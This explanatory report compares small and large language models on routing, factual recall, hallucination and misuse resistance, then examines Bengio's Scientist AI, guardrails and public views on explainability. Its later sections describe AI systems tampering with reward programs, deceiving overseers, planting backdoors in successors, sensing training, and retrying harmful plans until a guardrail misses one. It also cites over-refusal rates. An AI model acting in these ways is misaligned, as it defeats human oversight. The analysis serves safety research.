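Alternatively, the small model can try every task and pass those whose answers fail a check to the large model. The average cost per task is then s + φl, plus the cost of checking, where s and l are the costs of running the small and large models on one task and φ is the fraction of tasks passed on.

Routers also make mistakes. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) tested how well language models sort requests by type. The best model that a company could run itself, which had 3 billion parameters, sorted 79.3% of requests correctly and typically took about a second. DeepSeek-V3 sorted 83.0% correctly but exceeded the study's time limit. The study did not test whether better sorting led to better answers.

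Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The small model costs 1 cent per task and gets 98% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones right. The large model costs 10 cents per task and gets 99% of the easy tasks and 90% of the hard ones right. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of the router.

| Arrangement | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
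| Small model only | $10.00 | 116 |
| Large model only | $100.00 | 28 |
| Perfect router | $28.00 | 36 |
| Router that sorts 80% of each kind correctly | $38.80 | 50 |
| Cautious router (95% of hard tasks and 60% of easy ones) | $55.90 | 37 |

The 80% router saves $61.20 compared with using only the large model, but it causes about 22 more errors. It is worth using if an average error costs the company less than about $2.70. Errors may cost less than that in sorting email but not in approving refunds. The router wrongly gives 40 hard tasks to the small model, and those tasks account for 20 of its 50 errors. The cautious router avoids most of those errors by sending doubtful cases to the large model, and its break-even point is about $5 per error.

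Published results look better than this, but they come from favourable settings. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) collects several. A 2024 system called Hybrid LLM sent 40% of requests to the smaller of two models. Its score on an automatic measure of text quality didn't fall with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but fell by 2.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, this saves 36%. Another system, FrugalGPT, matched GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost on a task where most cases were easy. Each team chose the setting it reported, so a company with harder requests should expect to save less.

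### Where smaller models fall behind

Inkling-Small and Inkling make a useful pair because one company built both and tested them in the same way. These scores are from the model card:

| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 20.6% | 43.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.2% | 77.6% |
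| τ³-Banking (customer support with many steps) | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 40.1% | 36.5% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 77.4% | 77.1% |

The largest difference is in stored facts. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to have stored a minor politician's birthplace during training, and a smaller network has less room for such facts. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) independently found the same pattern. Inkling Small scored 40 on its Intelligence Index and Inkling scored 41, but on its factual test Inkling Small answered 31% of questions correctly and Inkling answered 40%. Artificial Analysis describes the lower factual score as typical of models with fewer total parameters.

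The evidence on long tasks is mixed. Inkling-Small did much worse than the larger model on the banking test. But on AA-Briefcase, which gives agents long office tasks, it got a higher rating, mostly for better presentation. The two models met about the same share of the detailed requirements (20% and 19%).

A small difference in accuracy per step can still matter a lot over a long task, unless the agent notices and corrects its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 98% per step, the figure is 67%. This weakens the argument that small models are good enough because most calls are easy.

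Inkling-Small beat Inkling on unfamiliar problems. Inkling-Small came out two weeks later and may have had better training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. It is clearly behind frontier models. It solved 84.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 97 to 98%, so it fails on at least five times as many. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 20.6%. Models that fit on a laptop would probably do worse than Inkling-Small, which has about ten times as many parameters as Inkling 2 Mini.

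### How long small models take to catch up

The latest estimate specifically for small models is from Epoch AI, whose data end in August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 performed as well as the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Whether a small model matches an earlier large one depends on the test. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of the time. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, which suggests a lag of about eight months. But Qwen3 trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, 71% to 75%, and users who compared anonymous answers rated o1 slightly higher.

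Newer estimates cover open models of any size. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged behind closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own combined index. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model first did. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

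One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Epoch AI thinks small open models are especially likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. If public tests understate the lag of small models by the same proportion, a lag of 6 to 12 months would become roughly 11 to 22. Nobody has measured this directly. The private results may also understate what open models can do, because testers often run these models through outside companies to protect the questions, and a faulty installation can lower the scores.

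Even an uncontaminated benchmark can make two models look more alike than they are. Developers like to test what a program can grade, so benchmarks contain many self-contained problems with clear answers and fewer vague requests. A combined score can also hide a large weakness, such as Inkling-Small's poor recall of facts.

### Looking facts up

A small model might make up for its lack of stored facts with retrieval, in which a system searches a database or the web and gives the model the text it finds. Suppose retrieval supplies a missing answer with probability r, for small and large models alike. The gap in accuracy between them is then multiplied by 1 − r. At r = 0.9, the Inkling models' gap of 23.3 points on SimpleQA Verified would fall to 2.3 points. At r = 0.5, it would fall to nearly 12.

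The BrowseComp scores suggest that retrieval can make up for much of a model's missing knowledge. Inkling-Small did as well as the larger Inkling model at finding obscure facts online, although it recalls far fewer without search. MiniMax M2.7 scored 13.5% on SimpleQA Verified but 76.3% on BrowseComp. This evidence is indirect because the two tests use different questions. A proper experiment would give both Inkling models the same questions with and without search.

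The banking test suggests the opposite. The agent can search a large collection of documents for the facts it needs, but Inkling-Small still completed far fewer tasks. Apparently a model can find a rule and still fail to apply it over several steps.

A model also has to detect when it needs to search. *KGHaluBench* (2026) measured how often models wrote about a person or thing without showing that they had recognised it. The rate averaged 54.75% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 11.91% for large proprietary ones. A model that confuses two people with the same name may search for the wrong one, or not search at all. A web search can also reveal some of the information a private model was meant to protect, although a company can avoid this by searching only its own documents.

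Retrieval seems to close much of the gap between small and large models on questions that a short passage can answer. It helps less with tasks that require a model to combine many facts or detect that one is missing.

### Wrong answers and withheld answers

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, published in September 2025, compares two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, an earlier version of the factual test above, and shows that two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The last two columns add scores that deduct one or three points for each wrong answer.

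| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini. It scores lower if each wrong answer deducts more than 2/49, or about 0.04, of a point. When the models gave an answer, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 46%. With a one-point penalty, even gpt-5-thinking-mini scores slightly below the 0 that a program would get by never answering these unusually hard questions.

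The penalty also determines when guessing makes sense. A model that is right with probability p gains p points on average and loses (1 − p)λ, where λ is the penalty. It should answer only if

p > λ/(1 + λ),

which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point one. With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. OpenAI objects to scoreboards that rank models by accuracy for this reason.

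Artificial Analysis' current benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, does penalize errors. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In a copy from 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%, which implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's published scores imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

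Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Suppose two models each give 30 wrong answers to 100 questions. If the first gets 20 right, its rate is 30/80, or 38%. If the second gets 60 right, its rate is 30/40, or 75%. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so it can make a more knowledgeable model look worse.

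Model size predicts accuracy much better than it predicts hallucination rate. The benchmark paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger open models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, got a better net score than some larger models.

The Inkling pair fits this finding. Inkling-Small's hallucination rate was 57% and Inkling's was 63%. Given the models' accuracy, these rates mean that Inkling-Small gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and Inkling to about 38%. The larger model got more right mainly because it answered questions that the smaller one declined to answer or answered only in part.

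The *KGHaluBench* result above, in which large models did much better, is only weak evidence against this because it measured whether a model recognised its subject at all. On a second measure, which checks the details, the error rate was only about 25% lower for the large models than for the smaller ones. The large models were also proprietary, so their training may account for part of the difference. A test of errors is therefore a better guide to a model's error rate than the model's size.

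### Whether smaller means safer

A model can only help with a crime as far as its abilities allow, which is the best reason to expect small models to be safer. Thinking Machines tested Inkling-Small on dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, including versions with refusals suppressed. It also found the model's capacity for deception and sabotage to be well below that of frontier models. It concluded that the model adds no material risk beyond that of existing open models. This standard is relative, so it becomes easier to meet each time someone releases a more capable open model.

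The protection is also temporary. If small models reach a given level of ability one or two years after the frontier does, any dangerous ability in today's best models may later be available on a laptop. And many kinds of misuse, such as sending abusive messages, don't require much ability.

The model card also has some evidence on refusals for ten models. On StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, all ten scored between 97.4% and 99.4%, too close to distinguish them. FORTRESS, which uses harder adversarial prompts, distinguishes them better. The table covers the seven models whose size is public. The last column shows how well they handled harmless requests, and a low score means they refused too many.

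| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Resisted adversarial prompts | Handled harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 230 | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| Inkling-Small | 276 | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 32.0% | 99.2% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 310 | 64.8% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 | 77.3% | 95.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| Inkling | 975 | 78.0% | 95.9% |

The rank correlation between size and resistance is only 0.14, but leaving out MiniMax M2.7 raises it to 0.83, so seven models are too few to show whether the two are related. Inkling-Small and DeepSeek V4 Flash are almost the same size but differ by about 40 points, which suggests that a developer's choices matter more than the number of parameters. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the safest of the 32 models in the comparison described at the start, is much smaller than any of the seven. But no model in the table would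 fit on an ordinary laptop, so the table provides no evidence about models that would.

Inkling-Small complied with adversarial prompts 28.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the larger Inkling. The smaller model may still do less harm overall if its help is much less useful to criminals, but it is riskier for misuse that both models can assist with equally well.

A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once somebody has downloaded the weights. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling-Small sometimes complies with indirectly worded harmful requests, and it recommends adding separate input and output filters. These can help a business protect its customers, but someone who wants harmful output will run the model without them.

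## Scientist AI, a design that predicts but does not act

A small model may be less dangerous because it can do less. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, wants to make very capable models safe by building them to answer questions without goals of their own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. They would keep the intelligence, try to eliminate the goals, and limit the system's effect on the world to the probabilities it reports.

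Today's leading models first learn to imitate human text and then learn to earn rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Bengio and colleagues worry that imitation passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards can teach a model to deceive the people who give them.

### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, stated as causes and effects. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The weight of a theory T, given data D, is proportional to

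2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D given T).

Each extra bit needed to describe a theory therefore halves its weight, and a theory gains weight if it made the observed data likely.

Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant proposes heating a reactor beyond its usual temperature. Two theories fit the plant's records equally well. Under theory A, the chance of a toxic leak is 0.1%. Under theory B, a valve sticks at high temperatures and the chance is 40%. The records can't settle the matter because nobody has run the reactor that hot. If B takes one more bit to describe, A gets a weight of 2/3 and B gets 1/3, so the estimated chance of a leak is

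2/3 × 0.1% + 1/3 × 40% = 13.4%.

A system that relied only on the best theory would report 0.1%. If the plant allows only actions with a risk below 1%, that system would approve the change and the system that averages would block it.

The estimated risk can fall as evidence comes in. Suppose the operators run a small, safe test and get a result that had a probability of 90% under A and 30% under B. That triples the odds in favour of A, from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. After three such results, the odds are 54 to 1 and the estimated risk is 0.8%, low enough to go ahead. If A was true all along, caution has delayed the plant by the time those tests took.

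Averaging doesn't always make a system more cautious. If B were the shorter theory, the estimated risk would be 40% using the best single theory and 27% using the average. Bengio and colleagues also suggest blocking an action if it is harmful under even one sufficiently plausible reading of the safety rules.

Neither approach helps if the true explanation is missing. If the heat will dissolve a seal and no theory mentions seals, the average can give a wrong answer high confidence. Bengio and colleagues compare looking for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, because in both cases nobody can be sure of having found them all. They would at least give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed.

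Unlike an ordinary language model, the design also treats statements in its training text as claims that may be false. If a manual describes the valve as safe, the training data record that the manual makes this claim, and the system has to estimate whether it is true. A model that only predicts text might answer that the valve is safe because people usually write that.

### More computing and slower answers

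Bengio and colleagues expect additional computing power to make Scientist AI both more accurate and safer. They compare the world to the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code but which takes a large neural network to play well. If the comparison holds, a fairly compact set of theories could generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine. Computing power, rather than the supply of human data, would then limit its training. The training goal also has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data and the starting weights, so more training should bring the answers closer to it.

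They make a similar argument about safety. If the data fully determine an answer, the system cannot choose a different one to influence the reader. By contrast, a model trained to earn rewards may use extra computing power to find rewards its designers didn't intend, for example by tampering with the program that awards them.

This guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited computing, so it gives little indication of how good a practical system would be. Even a perfect system would give the right probability based on its data, which could still be misleading. The comparison with Go also favours the design, because programmers gave the Go program the rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods have generally done less well when a system has to learn the rules itself. Researchers had tried the proposed methods for generating theories only on specialised problems,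 with theories short enough for small networks to handle.

The most obvious loss is autonomous action. A Scientist AI could estimate the chance that a flight will be cancelled but could not rebook the passenger. It would probably be slower, too. The inference machine can give a quick answer, but for hard questions it should generate several explanations and average over them. If it uses 20 explanations and each takes as much computing as a quick answer, the cost is 20 times as high. (The number is invented. Bengio and colleagues give no figure, and there is no finished system on which to measure one.)

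### Three proposed uses

The first use is scientific research. The system could suggest experiments by calculating how much each would reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. In the reactor example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 amount to 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and the small test removes 0.27 bits on average. A test removes none if A and B predict the same result. Scientists would run the experiments and add the results to the data.

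The second use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define a similar check for the system's own answers. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm.

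Raising the risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A guardrail that limits each answer to an increase of 0.5 would therefore block an answer that did the first and release one that did the second, even though the second adds ten times as many percentage points. Small increases can also build up. If 100 answers each added 0.05 and the effects accumulated, they would raise a risk of 1% to 60%, although every answer was well below the limit. Bengio and colleagues recognise this second problem and require a separate limit on the system's total effect. Their method also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency room.

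The third use is to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. An untrustworthy agent helping with this research could hide a back door in the code of its successor. A Scientist AI would be a better assistant if it really had no goals.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. He launched the non-profit in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. The plan was to demonstrate the method on open models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models.

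So far LawZero has published more theory than experiments. The one experiment on its research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not the Scientist AI design. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activations while it read one sentence of a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained.

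In January 2026 Bengio said that his research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin", as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. LawZero published its main result, the mathematical safety argument in *Safety from Honesty*, that July. The argument considers every predictor that training might produce and calls one dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. It groups the predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

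chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to miss 100 dangerous turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

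But errors in neural networks are often related. If 1% of predictors had a blind spot for slow psychological harm, that alone could cause all 10,000 errors, and R would be about 1%. The LawZero team calls its number illustrative and says the theorem doesn't require independence. It acknowledges that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove a small R by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

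The paper is also a specification for a system that LawZero has not yet built. For instance, it lists requirements for the program that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. The safety result does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents built on top of the predictor.

### Tools against agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that an AI that only gives advice will lose to one that acts. He points out that customers want to reach their destination, and directions are only a means to that. Waiting for a person's approval also slows decisions. If approval takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

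Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Agents can also learn more efficiently by choosing which data to collect. In some experiments, giving more trials to the quantities that are hardest to estimate can bring gains of 50% or more over giving each the same number.

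The first argument is strong against a Scientist AI that only advises people, and competition between developers makes it stronger. It is weaker against the guardrail, which lets an agent act without waiting for a person. The second argument uses a very broad definition of agency. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of its input to process as agency, while Bengio and colleagues worry about preferences over what happens in the world. Their design can choose informative experiments and spend longer on hard questions without such preferences. It can also use a search engine through separate code that people can inspect. No one yet knows whether this design would perform as well as an agent that learns freely from its own actions.

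A short program could also turn a predictor into an agent. It would query the predictor for what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next query and repeat. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes this loop and relies on guardrails, security and the law to prevent it. Those protections would fail if someone obtained the weights and ran them without the guardrails, as anyone can with an open model.

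Even an honest user could end up letting the AI act. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, notes that the best plan for achieving a goal uses the available resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. A tool asked for the best plan might therefore recommend that its owner let it act. Asking only for the probability that a given plan will work avoids this, but then someone else has to think of the plan.

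### Whether goals could arise anyway

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't keep AI systems docile just by wanting to. As training makes the systems more effective, they tend to behave more like agents.

Suppose a public forecast of a bank run can frighten customers into withdrawing their money, so that the true chance of a run is 5% if the AI forecasts 5%, and 90% if it forecasts 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system that had any goal besides accuracy could influence events by choosing between them. A developer who rewarded published forecasts for coming true might also teach the system to cause predictable events. LawZero's answer is to remove the training signal that would favour such behaviour.

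Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. The 2025 proposal suggests asking it what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, when several forecasts are consistent, separate code chooses among them using explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower risk of harm.

This removes one important reason for goals to develop, but a network could still happen to develop them while learning to predict. The 2025 proposal argues that a theory containing a hidden agenda would need a longer description, and that 10 extra bits would cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. But that applies to the theories the system considers, and the network that evaluates them could still have goals of its own. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such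 a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The 2026 paper says, more cautiously, that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

LawZero's short-term plan, to turn existing language models into guardrails, is less well protected. Those models have already learned by imitating people, so the argument for a Scientist AI trained from scratch doesn't apply to them.

### How capable the guardrail must be

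Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). Otherwise the agent might find a harmful plan that the guardrail doesn't understand. A company would therefore need two frontier-sized models. If it split a fixed training budget equally between them, the agent would get half the compute it would get without a guardrail. With compute growing fivefold a year, the delay formula used earlier gives a setback of ln 2/ln 5 years, or about five months. The delay would be longer if Scientist AI were harder to train than an ordinary model.

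A guardrail as capable as the agent may still fail if the agent can keep trying. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 300 different harmful plans has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The operator can reduce this risk by shutting the agent down after the first few blocked plans.

### Proofs that a computer can check

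Repeated attempts help when the checker makes no mistakes. Mathematicians have such a checker in proof assistants like Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing it looks.

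More computing power can therefore increase accuracy. If a language model's attempts to prove a theorem succeed 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. The kernel picks out the correct proof from the failed attempts. If every attempt fails, the user gets no proof rather than a wrong one.

Suppose instead that the checker is slightly unreliable, accepting every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts the 100 correct ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. Making a million attempts would produce more accepted answers, but about half would still be wrong. Raising the share of correct answers would require a better checker.

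Checkable proofs also take a lot of human work. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of study, the referees were only 99% certain that it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade writing a version that a computer could check, and finished in 2014.

Even then, the computer checks only the statement that people wrote down. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so with them 2 − 3 equals 0. A careless user can prove a theorem about subtraction that doesn't mean what they intended.

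Most practical questions have no equivalent of the kernel. Nobody can deduce from a list of axioms whether a reactor will leak, and people may disagree about what counts as harm. Forecasters can check their probabilities against what happens, but this takes many cases when the event is rare. About 3,000 similar actions would have to pass without harm before an observer could be 95% confident that the risk per action was below 0.1%. A new action has no earlier cases to count, and the only conclusive test of whether the reactor leaks is to heat it.

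## How developers, regulators and the public choose

When no program can check a model's answers, as Lean's kernel checks proofs, organisations often ask a person to do it. That person may find errors more easily if the model is readable. A readable model that makes more errors could still be the better choice, but only if the reviewer catches enough of them.

### When a less accurate model leaves fewer errors

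Suppose a transparent model has an error rate of e₁ and reviewers catch and correct a share c₁ of its errors. For an opaque model, the figures are e₂ and c₂. The transparent model leaves fewer errors if

e₁(1 − c₁) < e₂(1 − c₂).

If the transparent model is wrong 3% of the time and the opaque one 2%, the condition becomes c₁ > 1/3 + (2/3)c₂. The table applies this to 10,000 decisions, in which the transparent model makes 300 errors and the opaque one 200.

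| Share caught with the opaque model | Errors left by the opaque model | Share reviewers must catch with the transparent model to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 33% |
| 30% | 140 | 53% |
| 50% | 100 | 67% |
| 80% | 40 | 87% |

In every row, the share of errors that reviewers miss has to fall by a third for the transparent model to leave no more uncaught errors than the opaque one. If reviewers catch the same share of both models' errors, the transparent model always leaves 50% more uncaught. If the two models are equally accurate, as transparent and opaque models often are on tabular data, any improvement in catching errors is a gain.

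Reviewers also change answers that were right. Suppose they catch 60% of the transparent model's errors and 30% of the opaque model's, leaving 120 errors from the transparent model and 140 from the opaque one. The transparent model also gives 9,700 correct answers. If seeing its workings raises the share of correct answers that reviewers overturn by 0.2 percentage points, they add about 20 errors, which cancels its advantage.

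Transparency can also help before anyone reviews a case. Once someone noticed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, they could correct it for every future patient. If one such flaw causes a third of the transparent model's errors, fixing it lowers e₁ from 3% to 2%. The two models then perform equally well, even if reviewers get no better at checking individual cases.

### Whether people catch more errors

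*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether transparency helps reviewers. Participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some saw a version with two features and others one with eight, and some saw the amounts while others saw only the final price. With one exception, the predictions were the same for everyone, so differences in people's answers came from how the team presented the model.

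People who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following the predictions more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where people's own estimates were on average less accurate than the model's.

The team also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overvalued it because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the amount per bathroom could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the price less than people whose model was a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut by 90%, gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw how the model worked made worse estimates than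 those who didn't, and people with no model at all did better than either group.

The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of transparency almost vanished for participants who saw a note that the apartment was unusual.

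These experiments measured how far people moved from the model's price, not the share of errors they caught, so they don't provide values for c₁ and c₂. But they give no reason to assume that showing people a model's workings will raise c₁ above c₂. If the two are equal, a model that is wrong 3% of the time will leave more errors uncaught than one that is wrong 2% of the time. The two remedies would also work with an opaque model, so a hospital could use one and still ask doctors for their own judgment first and flag unusual patients.

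The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee however well they did. A specialist who spends a week studying a model's graphs has a different task from someone pricing twelve apartments in a row. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on transparency in quick reviews of individual cases than against using it to find flaws in the model.

### What members of the public prefer

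People may want an explanation even if it doesn't reduce errors, for example because they want to challenge a decision or do better next time. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) examines how people weigh explanations against accuracy. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers chose jurors to resemble the population of England in age, education and other respects. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted by secret ballot on which of three systems to use for each.

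| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health care scenarios, large majorities of jurors chose the most accurate system. One compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Jurors who preferred explanations thought these could help people improve their prospects and help staff find bias. Jurors may have chosen differently across scenarios because a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to write a better application, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

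On recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split equally among all three. With only 36 jurors in total, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between the kidney and criminal justice votes is too large to be due to chance.

The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. Evidence from Broward County suggests that a court might not have to choose between accuracy and explanation, since short rule lists there predicted new offences about as well as the alternatives. The jurors' votes show what they would accept if an explanation did reduce accuracy.

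*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In representative samples from the two countries, people rated the importance of explainable AI at about 3.7 out of 5 on average across 20 uses. They considered explainability most important for uses such as parole decisions and least important for ones such as organising photographs. The rating stayed above 3.7 even for systems that were 90% accurate.

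When people rate how important it is for an AI to explain its decisions, they don't have to give anything up in return. In two later studies, participants used a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or resources such as vaccines were scarce. People had also rated explanations as most important under these conditions.

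The preference for accuracy was mild. In the larger study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was 0.32 points from the middle of the scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly 60% of people would favour accuracy and 40% explanation. The wording may also have led people to favour accuracy, as Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge, because the instructions defined it in terms of making fewer mistakes. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone explains it, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would choose between error rates of 2% and 3%.

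The surveys and the juries gave different results for high-stakes decisions. Only 8 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for criminal justice, where the stakes are very high. None of the five uses in the slider studies involved courts, and the jurors had days to hear about bias. People may want accuracy when the main danger is a mistake and an explanation when they suspect the decision is unfair, which would be consistent with both results.

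### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. Under Article 86, if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly harms someone's interests, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

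In 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Medical devices are in the later group. The stand-alone systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, include AI for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review. Their original date was 2 August 2026, so people affected by them have to wait 16 months longer for the protection of Articles 13 and 15.

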